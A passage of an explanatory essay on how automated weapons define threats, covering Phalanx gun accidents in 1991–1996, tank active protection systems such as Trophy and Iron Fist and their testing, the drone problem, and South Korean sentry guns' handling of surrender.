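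They place the shooting during an Iraqi missile attack. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)*, the Navy's official history of the ship, puts that attack at 4:52 a.m. One missile fell into the sea, and the other flew towards Missouri at 605 knots, 375 feet above the water, until the British destroyer Gloucester shot it down. The history does not mention Jarrett's gun firing.

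The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* gives a different sequence. In this version, the morning missile never came within range of Jarrett's gun, and the shooting happened that afternoon, after Gloucester had left. Iraqi troops had dynamited an oil well. The crew of another British destroyer, Exeter, saw the smoke and warned the other ships that a missile was probably coming. Missouri launched chaff, which fell between the battleship and Jarrett, and Jarrett's gun locked on to the chaff.

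The War Zone's version is more convincing because it explains why the gun did not fire in the morning, and because film shot inside Missouri shows the crew bracing for a second missile that afternoon. If it is correct, Exeter's crew had raised a false alarm about smoke, no missile was in the air when Jarrett's gun fired, and the gun's target came from Missouri's precaution against the supposed missile.

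It is unclear whether the chaff met the gun's definition of a threat. Once chaff has spread out, it drifts with the wind, more slowly than the small attack boats that the original definition excluded. Just after launch it moves much faster, and chaff launched towards Jarrett would have been approaching, so it may have met the definition for a moment. Otherwise, the gun may have fired because of a fault, as the word "malfunctioned" implies.

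According to The War Zone, Missouri's crew switched all four of the battleship's own guns to automatic during the morning attack, when it also launched countermeasures, and none of the guns fired. This would be expected from the published tests, because a ship's own chaff moves away from it and its guns should discard the chaff as outbound. A neighbouring ship's gun may register the same chaff as inbound.

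Jarrett's crew had chosen automatic mode because they expected missiles, and Missouri's crew launched chaff for the same reason. Each precaution was reasonable by itself, but using both safely would have required the ships to coordinate or the gun to exclude decoys that a friendly ship had just launched.

### The Learjet off Taiwan

The deadliest accident has the most detailed public findings. On 17 September 1994, Taiwan's navy was rehearsing for the annual Han Kuang exercise off the island's south-east coast, with 3,000 invited civilians on the beach. A military contractor, Golden Eagle Air Transport, was using a leased Learjet 35A to tow a target for the ships to shoot at. At 2:02 p.m., the Phalanx on the frigate Cheng Kung hit the jet, which exploded in the air. All four people aboard died. They were civilians working for the contractor.

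In this kind of exercise, the aircraft flies past the ship first, towing the target on a long cable. The gun must not fire until the aircraft has passed into a safe zone, and must then fire before the target arrives. The Learjet was flying at 250 knots (129 metres per second) and 1,200 feet, with the target at about 300 feet.

The cable was 10,000 feet long instead of the usual 13,000 to 15,000, because the contractor wanted the pilot to be able to get clear of mountains more than 2,700 feet high close to the coast. At 250 knots, the target would pass the ship about 24 seconds after the aircraft, compared with 31 to 36 seconds on a normal cable. If the gun was to open fire with the target 2 km away, the crew had about 8 seconds after the aircraft passed overhead to confirm that it was clear and release the gun, compared with 15 to 20 seconds on a normal cable.

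The captain worried that the crew would not open fire in time and ordered automatic mode. According to the defence ministry's investigators, this setting skipped important safety steps.

The gun opened fire 3.9 seconds too early. The aircraft was flying at 250 knots, so it was about 500 metres short of where it should have been, and the target was 3 km behind it.

#### The aircraft and the three tests

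The Learjet was approaching until it passed the frigate, so it met the first of the published conditions. It must also have met the speed condition. The gun's actual limits that day are not public, but they had to include the 250-knot target the crew wanted it to fire on, and the Learjet towing that target was flying at the same speed. Taiwanese editorials complained afterwards that the target resembled a missile in neither speed nor altitude, so the exercise could prove little about the gun. The slow target also required speed limits wide enough to include an ordinary business jet.

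Whether the Learjet could still have turned to hit the ship depends on when the software checked. If the jet was due to pass directly overhead, its closest approach would have been about its altitude, 366 metres. To hit the ship from 2 km away, it would have had to descend that far in 15.6 seconds. By the formula *a* = 2*d*/*t*², this takes a downward acceleration of about 0.3 *g*, which is easy for a Learjet. At 500 metres, with 3.9 seconds left, the formula gives 4.9 *g* and the more accurate calculation for a circular path gives about 3.2 *g*, both more than a business jet can manage.

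The aircraft therefore met all three conditions for most of its approach. If the software was still checking and allowed only for turns a business jet can make, the aircraft should have stopped meeting them shortly before the gun fired. But a rule designed for missiles would have to allow for much sharper turns. The software may also stop checking once the gun has locked on, which published accounts neither confirm nor rule out.

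The target followed the Learjet on the same heading and at the same speed, but lower and 24 seconds behind. Both met the same three tests, so any rule based on those tests that selected the target would select the Learjet first.

#### How the safeguards failed

The gun could not exclude the aircraft as a target, so people had to. Under the standard procedure, the crew could release the gun only after the pilot reported "On top. Cleared to fire" and the frigate's air controller repeated the clearance. The crews had already departed from this wording in a run the day before, when the controller called "Ready", the pilot answered "On top", and the ship fired on the basis of that exchange.

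On the 17th, the controller told the pilot to "Prepare on top". The pilot, who had not reached the safe zone, replied "OK, ready", apparently meaning ready for the next step. The weapons officer took the reply as clearance and engaged the gun.

The aircraft was also running about 20 seconds late. On schedule, it would have been almost 2.6 km farther along when the gun fired, about 2 km past the point of clearance, with the target about 1 km short of that point and well within range. Investigators did not report that anyone was relying on the timetable, but an officer expecting clearance at about that moment would have found it easier to interpret an ambiguous reply as clearance.

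Several other people should have caught the mistake. The investigators judged that the most serious error was the captain's failure to post a spotter on deck to confirm the aircraft's position by eye. The tactical action officer, who should also have been following the aircraft, was relaying messages between the bridge and the combat information centre, the room from which a crew fights the ship. The missile officer was supposed to find the target on the gun's radar before firing, but the captain had sent that officer to the bridge to help with navigation. The frigate was short of crew and had been in service for only about a year.

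The weapons officer had also told the crew to report only the target's track, not the aircraft's. This reduced chatter at a busy moment, but it also prevented anyone from comparing the two tracks to check which object the gun had locked on to.

Nobody was working at the remote control panel in the combat information centre either, so the captain could not use its disengage button. Once the gun was firing, the button would probably have been too late, because a burst lasts only seconds and the crew would first have had to realise that something was wrong. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that when a US Navy cruiser shot down one of the Navy's own jets with a missile in 2024, the officer overseeing the battle did not order a halt for almost five minutes. Cheng Kung's panel would have been more useful earlier, if somebody had used it to hold the gun back until the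 aircraft had passed.

The gun's definition of a threat changed on the day. According to the Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates official misconduct, a technical consultant from the manufacturer increased the gun's radar detection range at the navy's request. A longer range would let the gun start tracking the aircraft earlier, while the target was still far behind it. Cheng Kung's crew had practised with this contractor before and found the short cable workable, but those runs did not test the new setting.

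A legislator and former general told reporters that the navy had planned to use larger guns but switched to Phalanx only three days before, to impress the audience by destroying the target at once. If so, the crew had little time to work out what the change required of them.

The defence ministry's investigators said the gun was in automatic mode, but the Control Yuan criticised the crew for disregarding its automatic functions and resorting to manual control. They could both be right if the crew held the gun back by hand and then released it to fire by itself when they thought they had clearance. The Control Yuan also found that the gun had locked on to the aircraft with live rounds ready to fire.

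A court martial gave the captain and two other officers probation. The Control Yuan published its censure of the military in March 1995.

### The bomber at the Pacific exercise

On 4 June 1996, during the multinational Rim of the Pacific exercise, an American A-6E Intruder was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The destroyer's Phalanx gun shot down the Intruder instead of the target. Both crew members ejected, and a boat from the Yūgiri picked them up within minutes.

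The first explanation was a fault in the gun. Japanese defence officials said that its programming was supposed to prevent it from shooting down the plane, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). It is hard to see how the published tests could have protected the plane, since the bomber and the target had the same speed and heading. The officials may have meant another safeguard, such as a distance limit, or they may have misunderstood the gun.

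In October, Japan's Defense Agency announced a different cause. It found that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the ship contacted the plane to confirm its position, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The agency also blamed the captain for failing to notice the mistake.

Other accounts say the gun locked on to the wrong object. In one version, it locked on to the Intruder from the start. In another, it first locked on to the target and then followed the cable up to the aircraft. An early order and a wrong lock could both have happened, and the first version fits the Defense Agency's finding well. If the officer ordered the gun to fire while the Intruder was still approaching, the Intruder was the nearest object that met the conditions. It was also much larger than the target, which the Aviation Safety Network's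 *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, a user-contributed record, describes as 2 metres long and 18 centimetres in diameter.

Sources disagree about the length of the cable. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that US officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official said the cable was only 100 metres long. The Aviation Safety Network entry gives 5.5 to 6 km. At the Intruder's speed of 340 knots, a 2.5-mile gap put the target about 23 seconds behind the aircraft. A 100-metre cable would have put it about half a second behind, too close to carry out the exercise safely, so that figure is probably a mistake.

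The Virginian-Pilot notes that crews could set the gun to fire within two seconds of detecting a target. With that setting, the order to fire is the last point at which a person can reliably prevent a mistake. The captain would have had to notice the gunnery officer's error almost immediately.

The Taiwanese and Japanese investigators rightly blamed the crew, because officers had skipped steps that would have saved the aircraft. But in both exercises the crew had only seconds to supply, by radio or by eye, a fact that the gun could not measure. Better discipline makes that error rarer, but it would be impossible only if the gun could not fire until something confirmed that the aircraft had passed, or if no crewed aircraft flew in front of the target.

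The War Zone points out that the cameras on later versions of Phalanx can also help prevent such accidents. They help only if the crew has assigned someone to look and allowed enough time, and Cheng Kung's captain had not done this.

### The cases by type of failure

| Case | Which conditions the object met | What the definition lacked | What people did | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antrim, 1983 | Probably all three, as the intended target | Where the wreckage would go | Engaged the drone at close range | Correct engagement, harmful debris |
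| El Paso, 1989 | Probably all three, while falling | Whether the wreck was still dangerous, and which ship lay behind it | Held a live firing with another ship within range | End condition |
| Jarrett, 1991 | Unclear, perhaps all three for a moment | Who had launched the chaff, and which ship lay behind it | Used chaff and an automatic gun close together | False alarm or malfunction |
| Cheng Kung, 1994 | All three for most of the approach | That the aircraft was friendly and carried people | Misheard a clearance with no spotter posted | False alarm after a human exclusion failed |
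| Yūgiri, 1996 | Probably all three | That the aircraft was friendly and carried people | Ordered fire before confirming the aircraft's position | False alarm after a human exclusion failed |

In a sixth Phalanx accident, in May 1994, the gun on the USS Lake Erie fired two rounds during a maintenance test while the ship was berthed in Pearl Harbor. Sailors had not carried out the required inspections properly and had missed the rounds in the ammunition drive. There were no reported injuries. The table omits this accident because no object had met any of the gun's conditions for a threat.

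These cases show some ways a threat definition can fail, but not how often it does. Two Phalanx guns shot down aircraft that were towing targets. The loss rate would be one in 500, which no air force would accept, if navies had flown 1,000 such runs past Phalanx guns by then, but only one in 50,000 if they had flown 100,000. No public source gives the number of runs, or the hours that guns have spent in automatic mode with harmless objects nearby.

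The list of cases is probably incomplete. These accidents became known because somebody died, an aircraft was lost or the bullets hit a famous battleship. If a gun fired on a flock of birds and hit only water, the incident might be recorded only in the ship's log. Near misses are even less likely to become public, although they would be better evidence of how well the threat definition works.

Phalanx guns have done most of their firing in exercises, where navies deliberately fly drones and aircraft towards them, so the four exercise accidents do not show that the guns are safer in combat. The cases also do not show whether automatic mode is more dangerous than manual. Jarrett's gun was in automatic mode and Yūgiri's fired after an officer's order, but comparing the modes would require knowing how many hours the guns spent in each and how much traffic was around the ships at the time.

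No comparable Phalanx accident since 1996 seems to have become public. Cameras and stricter procedures may have helped, or navies may have flown fewer aircraft past armed guns. Estimating the accident rate from this record would require knowing the number of runs. If *n* independent runs produce no accidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For example, 3,000 runs without a loss would still be consistent with a rate of one aircraft lost in every 1,000 runs.

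## How vehicle protection systems decide that a projectile will hit

Phalanx treats an object as a threat if it could turn and hit the ship, a test that many harmless aircraft also meet. Active protection systems use a stricter test. They measure a projectile's path and fire only if that path ends at the vehicle. This works because the projectile is already too close to change course much by the time they decide.

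### How Trophy handles a rocket

Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael, has small radars around the vehicle that together cover every direction. When they detect an object, a computer classifies and tracks it, calculates where an interceptor could meet it and alerts the crew. Trophy fires only if the object endangers the vehicle. Leonardo DRS's sales brochure *Trophy Active Protection and Hostile Fire Detection System for Armored Vehicles* (2022) describes this sequence.

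Most of what the radars detect in a battle is no danger to a tank. *Trophy APS*, a 2018 Breaking Defense article based on an interview with a Rafael official, reports that the computer has to ignore passing bullets and a bird landing on the turret. Rafael does not publish the criteria. The computer probably relies heavily on speed and the strength of the radar echo, since a bird is far slower than a rocket, and a rifle bullet is much smaller and usually faster.

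According to the official, Trophy's computer alerts the crew and nearby vehicles once it classifies a threat as real, but launches an interceptor only if the threat will also probably hit. The warning includes the shooter's position, because the track that shows where the rocket is going also shows where it came from. Rafael wants crews to shoot back at that position, so a false warning could also lead to someone's death.

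All this happens faster than a crew can follow. After Trophy's first combat interception, near Gaza in 2011, an Israeli officer told reporters that the system had worked automatically. Army Technology reported that the soldiers "were not even sure" anyone had fired a missile at them.

### Why predicted impact is a safer test than approach

Suppose a rocket flies down a street at 200 metres per second and will pass 5 metres to one side of a tank. When it is 100 metres away, it is getting closer to the tank at 99.9 percent of its speed, so a test that checks only whether it is approaching would count it as a threat. Extending the rocket's path in a straight line shows that it will miss.

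A straight-line prediction is unreliable for a ship's gun because the target may have half a minute to turn. A rocket 50 metres from a tank has only a quarter of a second left. By the formula from the ship example, *d* = ½*at*², even if the rocket could accelerate sideways at 1 *g*, it would move only about 30 centimetres in that time. At that range, whether the rocket could hit the tank is therefore almost the same question as whether it will.

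Predicting impact also makes the shooter's identity much less important. The Learjet off Taiwan and the Intruder near Hawaii met Phalanx's tests but were harmless, because their crews did not intend to attack. Very few harmless objects fly straight at a tank at a rocket's speed. A rocket about to hit a tank will do the same damage whether an enemy or a confused ally launched it, and the crew would want to stop it in both cases.

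The prediction is never exact. If a radar measured the rocket's direction to within one degree, the predicted point of impact would be uncertain by about 1.7 metres when the rocket was 100 metres away, and by 35 centimetres at 20 metres. A tank is only about 4 metres wide. Designers can allow a margin around the vehicle, so that the system also fires at some rockets that would narrowly miss, or they can wait for a better prediction and intercept the rocket closer to the hull.

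Some weapons can also damage a vehicle without touching it. Russia's Arena system ignores projectiles that will miss, but it is supposed to stop weapons that work by a "near miss", according to its maker's catalogue entry, *Arena-E Active Protection System*. What counts as a miss must therefore depend on the kind of weapon, so the computer has to classify the projectile correctly before it can judge whether the path is dangerous.

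### Other designs and how late they decide

The Soviet Union built the first operational active protection system, Drozd, in the late 1970s. When its radar detected a projectile travelling between 70 and 700 metres per second, Drozd fired a rocket that burst into fragments in front of the projectile. The system covered only the front of the tank, and the crew pointed it by turning the turret, according to Defense Update's *DROZD Hard-Kill Active Defense System*.

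Arena followed in the 1990s, after Chechen fighters with rocket-propelled grenades had destroyed many Russian tanks in Grozny. *Learning From Their Mistakes* (Geibel, 1997), an article in the US Army's armour magazine, gives the same speed range for Arena as for Drozd. Arena ignored outgoing rounds, near misses, birds, bullets and splinters.

The upper speed limit of 700 metres per second may partly reflect how quickly Arena could react. According to published figures, that version of Arena detected a projectile at 50 metres and needed 0.07 seconds to react. An object travelling at the speed limit covers 50 metres in 0.071 seconds, so it is almost exactly the fastest object that Arena had time to stop. The limit also helped to exclude bullets.

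Iron Fist, from the Israeli company Elbit, combines radar with optical sensors. It launches a small explosive projectile that bursts near the threat and away from the vehicle (Dunn, 2023, *Army announces improved test results in lightweight active protection systems*). Iron Fist is much lighter than Trophy, so it suits troop carriers and other vehicles that could not carry Trophy.

The American company Artis designed Iron Curtain to wait the longest before firing. According to Army Technology, its radar detected and tracked an incoming round and armed the system, which fired only after an optical sensor had classified the round. It stopped the round inches from the vehicle. Shephard's *Artis declares Iron Curtain APS ready for deployment* reports that one purpose of the two independent sensors was to reduce false alarms.

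Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more real threats. Suppose each sensor wrongly accepts one harmless object in a thousand and recognises 95 percent of real rockets. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same harmless object only once in a million, which cuts false alarms a thousandfold. But both will recognise only about 90 percent of real rockets, which roughly doubles the missed threats. The mistakes are also unlikely to be fully independent, since dust or heavy rain can affect both sensors at once.

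| System | Evidence before firing | Where it stops the projectile | Cost of stopping it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drozd | Radar measurements of speed and direction | Several metres from the tank | Fragments spread around the tank |
| Arena (1990s) | Radar shows a speed within the limits and a path that will hit | A few metres from the tank | A danger zone for infantry |
| Trophy | Radar identifies an anti-tank weapon on a path that will hit | Away from the vehicle, at an unpublished distance | Debris that the tank's armour must absorb |
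| Iron Fist | Radar and optical sensors identify a threat | Away from the vehicle | An explosion in the air nearby |
| Iron Curtain | Radar detects it, then an optical sensor classifies it | Inches from the vehicle | Damage to the vehicle's own armour |

### The people beside the vehicle

Predicted impact measures danger only to the vehicle. A rocket that will miss the tank and hit the soldiers walking behind it does not meet the definition, so a system working correctly will let it pass. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that existing weapons cannot detect whether civilians surround a target. People therefore have to keep bystanders away or restrict the system.

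The interception can hurt bystanders too. Arena's catalogue entry gives a danger zone for infantry with a radius of 20 to 30 metres and describes this as small. At 30 metres, the zone covers about 2,800 square metres, or two-fifths of a football pitch. Soldiers can stay outside it in open country, but they may have no room to do so in a narrow street, where the residents also won't know about the danger zone.

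Rafael, Trophy's maker, claims a much lower risk. Trophy aims its slugs at one point on the warhead to disable it without setting it off. The Rafael official told Breaking Defense that even when the warhead does explode, the risk of harm to nearby troops or civilians is below 1 percent. The article does not give the number of people or their distance from the explosion. If the figure is per explosion and the true risk is just under 1 percent, about ten in every thousand such explosions near people would hurt somebody.

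Seven of the Army's 2017 Trophy tests collected data on fragments to assess how they might injure soldiers on foot, according to the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). The public summary omits the results.

Bystanders are also in danger if Trophy does not intercept a real rocket, because the warhead may explode against the tank beside them. Intercepting the rocket may well injure fewer people than letting it hit. A false alarm exposes bystanders to the dangers of an interception without protecting them from a rocket, so it does them more net harm than the average risk per interception would suggest.

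Israeli procedure requires infantry to stay well away from armoured vehicles, mainly to avoid being run over. In combat, soldiers often shelter behind tanks anyway, and the Rafael official said that this had not changed with Trophy. Rafael took this as a sign of how safe Trophy is. It also means that an instruction to keep clear is a weak safeguard, because soldiers ignore it when they are under fire.

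Leonardo DRS's brochure describes another safeguard, safety zones for friendly troops that the user can define. American sergeants who tried Iron Fist on the Bradley troop carrier in September 2022 suggested a similar feature, according to DOT&E's *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley*. It would let the commander put chosen protection zones on standby while soldiers got in and out. That would leave the vehicle open to a rocket from the directions those zones cover, a risk the sergeants presumably accepted.

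The Army tested these procedures less thoroughly than the interceptors. In late 2018, a tank platoon with Trophy fought a mock battle in Texas. The exercise had no system for simulating casualties as they happened, which made it harder for the platoon to work out tactics for using Trophy, according to DOT&E.

### What the American tests found

The US Army decided in 2016 to buy active protection systems quickly and began testing Trophy on Abrams tanks, Iron Fist on Bradleys and Iron Curtain on the wheeled Stryker. The 2017 live-fire tests of Trophy consisted of 46 events. Twenty-nine checked basic abilities that the maker claimed. Eight used harder conditions, such as two rockets at once, foliage, or scrap metal on the ground that might confuse the radar. The other nine used inert rounds against a Marine Corps tank with its hull or turret moving.

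Trophy countered two of the three classes of threat in these tests. DOT&E thought this result was probably "optimistic". If Rafael did not expect Trophy to succeed in one of the basic tests, the program manager changed or dropped that test. The Army also let Rafael provide exclusion zones and fix software beforehand, and it postponed the tests in rain and in towns.

Breaking Defense, in an article that draws on Rafael, gave a much more favorable impression of the same period, reporting that American testers fired at a tank with Trophy 48 times "without a kill". This is compatible with DOT&E's account, since a projectile can get past the interceptor without destroying the tank, and the count includes only shots that were fired. But the result gives little indication of how Trophy would perform against an enemy who chose the shots.

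Whether Iron Curtain succeeded in testing depends on how success is defined. In *Iron Curtain Outperforms in Government Testing; Active Protection System Ready for Deployment*, Artis announced that the system had "hit and killed 100 percent of the shots" in one series of government tests. In its report for fiscal year 2018, DOT&E agreed that Iron Curtain had become better at intercepting since earlier tests. However, the Stryker's armour was regularly damaged even when the interception succeeded, and the system had trouble in low light and simulated rain. The Army then tested two alternatives, including a lighter Trophy, and chose none of the three systems.

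Iron Curtain could predict well and had a small danger zone because it waited until the last moment, but a Stryker's armour was too thin to stop the rocket's remains. A heavy tank's armour might have stopped them. DOT&E has repeatedly found that an Abrams's armour adequately protects its crew from the debris after a successful Trophy interception.

Iron Fist failed often at first, largely because of dud interceptors and power failures in the launcher. The Army's product manager said in Defense News' *With issues resolved, Bradley to get Iron Fist protection system* (2023) that the system countered 50 percent of threats in 2018 and 70 percent in harder tests in 2022. The biggest change was to the software that identifies threats and calculates a response. Because the later tests were harder, the system probably improved by more than 20 points.

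Elbit made so many software and calibration changes during the 2022 tests that the 70 percent figure does not describe any one version of Iron Fist. For this reason, DOT&E declined to assess the system as a finished product. It also reported continuing deficiencies.

Later tests of Trophy were more realistic. In fiscal year 2022, the Army ran 39 live-fire tests against a fully working tank, some with walls, other vehicles or gunfire nearby. Trophy intercepted most of the threats. A year later, DOT&E wrote in *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Packages (SEPs) and Active Protection System (APS)* that Trophy works "with exceptions for certain range conditions and engagement profiles". The exceptions are classified, as they should be while crews depend on the system.

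"Most" is also hard to judge because the Army had never documented what Trophy needed to achieve. DOT&E's *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Package version 3 (SEPv3) Tank* reported in 2021 that this lack of operational requirements affected both test planning and the assessment of whether the results were good enough. The Army had bought a finished product with a built-in threat definition, without stating which threats it wanted the system to stop.

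Israel has since used Trophy on a far larger scale. The Israeli military estimates that Trophy intercepted thousands of missiles and rockets in the war that began in October 2023, at a rate of 85 percent, according to Greenberg (2026), in *New Trophy deal expands defensive suite's Leopard 2 A8 tank user base*. At that rate, about 350 would get through for every 2,000 that Trophy stopped, though not all would penetrate the armour. The estimate comes from a satisfied user and is given without an explanation of which shots it counts. A rocket that would have missed anyway should not count as a failure if Trophy does not intercept it.

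None of this tests the maker's claim of a very low false alarm rate. Trophy had run for more than a million hours by early 2021, according to Israel Hayom's *Israeli tank protection system has transformed land warfare* (2021). Even one false firing per 10,000 hours would mean more than 100 false firings in that time. The claim may well be true, since repeated firings at nothing among infantry would be hard to hide, but only Rafael and its customers have the data to check it.

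### Drones and an outdated definition

The designers of these systems expected rockets and missiles that arrive fast and on a fairly flat path. Drozd and the first Arena ignored anything slower than 70 metres per second, which was a simple and effective way to exclude birds when nobody attacked tanks with slow weapons. Armies later began flying small explosive drones into vehicles or using them to drop munitions from above. These drones can be as deadly as a rocket even when they fly slower than the limit.

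The target profile still described rockets as well as before, but it had not changed as the set of intended targets grew. The product manager told Defense News that the Army's requirement for Iron Fist did not mention drones, and that interest in countering them came only after the fighting in Ukraine.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones to drop small munitions on Israeli Merkava tanks. According to The War Zone's *Trophy Armored Vehicle Protection System Gains New Ability To Defeat Drones*, the tanks' Trophy systems had known limits against attacks from steeply above, but it is unclear whether they were on at the time. Either their threat profile did not cover the munitions or they were switched off. Israeli crews soon fitted metal screens over their turrets, as Russian and Ukrainian crews had done, which need no threat definition and cannot shoot anybody by mistake.

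Public figures on losses do not show how many were caused by drones. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to equip combat engineering vehicles with Iron Fist active protection system* reports that Israel has lost 32 heavy engineering vehicles since that October to explosives, missiles, mortars and drones combined. In October 2026, the paper reported that the army would fit Iron Fist to such vehicles, mainly to protect them against anti-tank missiles.

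In October 2024, Rafael unveiled a revised Trophy that can engage drones and other attacks from above. Rafael's video shows the system destroying a target drone, but the company would not say how the revision works or when it was first added. Janes' *IDF to receive improved Trophy APS* describes a newer version with an electro-optical sensor as well as radar, though this may not be the same revision.

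Armies have bought active protection systems without waiting for public test results. In January 2026, Rafael announced a €300 million deal to put Trophy on the Leopard 2 tanks of Lithuania, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Croatia. Breaking Defense's *Army inks Iron Fist buy for Bradley fleet* (2024) reported that the US Army had bought a small quantity of Iron Fist that year. According to Defense Update, the Army began fielding it on Bradleys in 2025, with its ability to stop drones as a selling point. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no entry on either system. Militaries are also looking elsewhere for ways to stop drones. Walla's *המענה לאיום הרחפנים*, an Israeli news report, describes joint trials with the United States of about 20 systems for intercepting them.

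Russia's experience suggests that the problem is difficult. The maker of Arena-M, the current version, told Janes in February 2025 that it had integrated the system on the army's T-90M tanks. But the Russian analyst Viktor Murakhovsky wrote that its radar and software could not reliably pick out small drones from the background. Litnarovych's *Russia's Cutting-Edge Arena-M APS Still Can't Stop FPV Drones* reports his criticism and adds that no front-line units have received Arena-M in operational numbers. The article was written for a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, which has a strong motive to repeat the criticism, though Murakhovsky has less reason to invent it.

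#### What a wider profile lets in

Lowering the minimum speed to fix this would cause more false firings, because many more harmless objects are slow than fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radar detects 5 harmless fast objects and 500 harmless slow ones an hour, and the software mistakes one in 10,000 of either kind for a threat. The fast objects would cause a false firing every 2,000 hours, and the slow ones would cause one every 20 hours. Even if the software became a hundred times better at rejecting slow objects, false firings would still be twice as frequent as with the higher minimum speed.

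Predicting impact is also much less reliable against a drone. A drone flying at 30 metres per second takes 1.7 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. In that time, the same sideways acceleration of 1 *g* that moved the rocket 30 centimetres could move the drone almost 14 metres. Its present path is a poor guide to where it will end up, because the pilot has time to change course. A system that waits for a collision course may have to fire very late, but one that fires at anything that could still turn and hit uses Phalanx's broader test in a place where there are soldiers nearby rather than open sea.

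Friendly drones raise the question of intent again. Soldiers rarely fire rockets at their own tanks, but they routinely fly drones close to them to scout ahead or deliver supplies. A drone returning to its crew can look just like an attacking one.

Misidentifying a threat can lead to injuries, as an incident with larger air defences in northern Israel shows. After sirens warned of a hostile aircraft, the military launched interceptors at a suspicious object, which it later called a false identification. Fragments from the interceptors injured a reservist, according to Israel National News.

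Drones fly slowly enough to leave a second or two for more checks. Designers could keep the old rule for rockets and require a camera to confirm radar detections of slow objects. EDR Magazine's *Artis reveals Sentinel active protection system to counter drones and FPVs* describes a successor to Iron Curtain in which radar first detects the threat and the computer combines radar and optical data before firing. In *Sentinel active protection system*, Artis says that using two sensors "essentially eliminates" false alarms, but it had similar confidence in Iron Curtain. Even a camera that can distinguish drones from birds cannot identify whose drone it has detected.

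## How sentry guns decide that a person is a threat

Sentry guns have as much trouble telling friendly people from hostile ones as vehicle systems have with drones. Someone walking towards a border fence at night may be an infiltrator, a soldier who wants to defect, a farmer who has lost the path or a member of a friendly patrol. All four have the same shape and body heat and walk at about the same speed. A frightened farmer may even crouch and move from cover to cover, as an infiltrator would.

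The tests that work for missiles are of little use for people. Approaching the border is not a sign of attack, because defectors have to approach it too. Trophy can ignore who launched a rocket because it predicts the rocket's impact, but this test doesn't work for a person, who does no damage just by arriving and is dangerous only if they intend harm. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that sentry guns recognise targets mainly by heat and motion, and so cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers.

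Designers therefore replaced intent with two things a machine can check: where the person is, and how the person responds to a challenge.

### From detection to firing on the SGR-A1

South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry robot first had to find a human shape. Velez-Green gives its detection range as two miles by day and one by night. Kumagai (2007), in *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone*, reports that pattern-recognition software distinguished humans from animals and other objects. This was necessary because the demilitarized zone has few people and has become one of the world's largest nature reserves. According to StrategyPage (2020), "intruders" there are usually four-legged animals.

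The next condition was the person's location. Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, said, "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy." The legal researcher Brehm quotes this remark from the same magazine article in *Defending the Boundary* (2017).

The robot could then issue a spoken warning. Early descriptions say it could also demand a password from someone who came close. As with identification friend or foe for aircraft, a correct answer is good evidence that someone is a friend, but silence is poor evidence that they are an enemy, since farmers and defectors don't know the password either.

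If the response was wrong, the robot could raise an alarm or use force. When the government unveiled the robot, the Commerce Ministry said it could fire rubber bullets or a machine gun, according to The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border*.

The table applies this sequence to five people who might be in the strip. Their reactions are guesses, not test results.

| Person in the strip | Human shape in a forbidden place? | Likely reaction to a challenge | Result if the rule alone decided |
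|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltrator | Yes | Hides, runs or shoots | Hostile, correctly |
| Defecting soldier | Yes, and may carry a rifle | Raises both hands, or panics | Depends on a gesture |
| Lost farmer | Yes | Freezes or runs away | Hostile, wrongly |
| Member of a friendly patrol | Yes | Gives the password | Friendly, if the microphone picks it up |
| Wounded soldier | Yes | None | Hostile, wrongly |

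The rule separates threats from other people only by their response to the challenge, so it depends on everyone hearing and understanding the challenge and staying calm enough to react as expected.

A person usually has time to make the decision instead of the gun. The SGR-A1's machine gun had a range of about 800 metres. Someone detected a mile away at night, walking steadily towards the gun at 1.4 metres per second, would take almost ten minutes to come within range. Hills and trees would shorten that, but even one minute is far more than a tank's protection system has. Velez-Green argues that automatic fire would still help against a sniper, who might escape while an operator decided, or against waves of attackers at several points at once. These are real cases, but the attackers in them have probably identified themselves by shooting or by arriving in large numbers, unlike a person who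 is simply walking alone towards the gun.

### Recognising surrender

The SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise surrender. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the sign as arms held high, and Velez-Green also includes dropping any weapon. Because surrender excludes a person from being classed as a threat, the system needs a second profile to detect it.

That second profile is much narrower than the group it stands for. Brehm's 2019 policy note for Article 36 lists the people whom the laws of war protect as being out of the fight, including those who have clearly expressed an intention to surrender and those who are defenceless because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. An unconscious soldier or someone with a broken shoulder can't raise both arms, and a mother carrying a child may not want to.

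Raised arms are harder to detect at a distance. StrategyPage reports that the Super aEgis II, a later South Korean sentry gun, has a loudspeaker that can reach people 3,000 metres away. Sound takes nearly nine seconds to travel that far. Without magnification, a person at that distance looks about as tall as a 1.7-millimetre mark seen from three metres. A zoom lens helps, but the software still has to find both arms, perhaps through rain or branches.

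Brehm cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow's objection that signals of surrender depend on context, so recognising them requires understanding what someone intends. If he is right, a system that recognises surrender has to judge intent, which is the problem its designers were trying to avoid. A gesture detector would still prevent a wrongful shooting each time it recognised a surrender and the gun held fire. It would be much less useful for concluding that people whose surrender it didn't detect have chosen to fight.

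### Could the SGR-A1 fire by itself?

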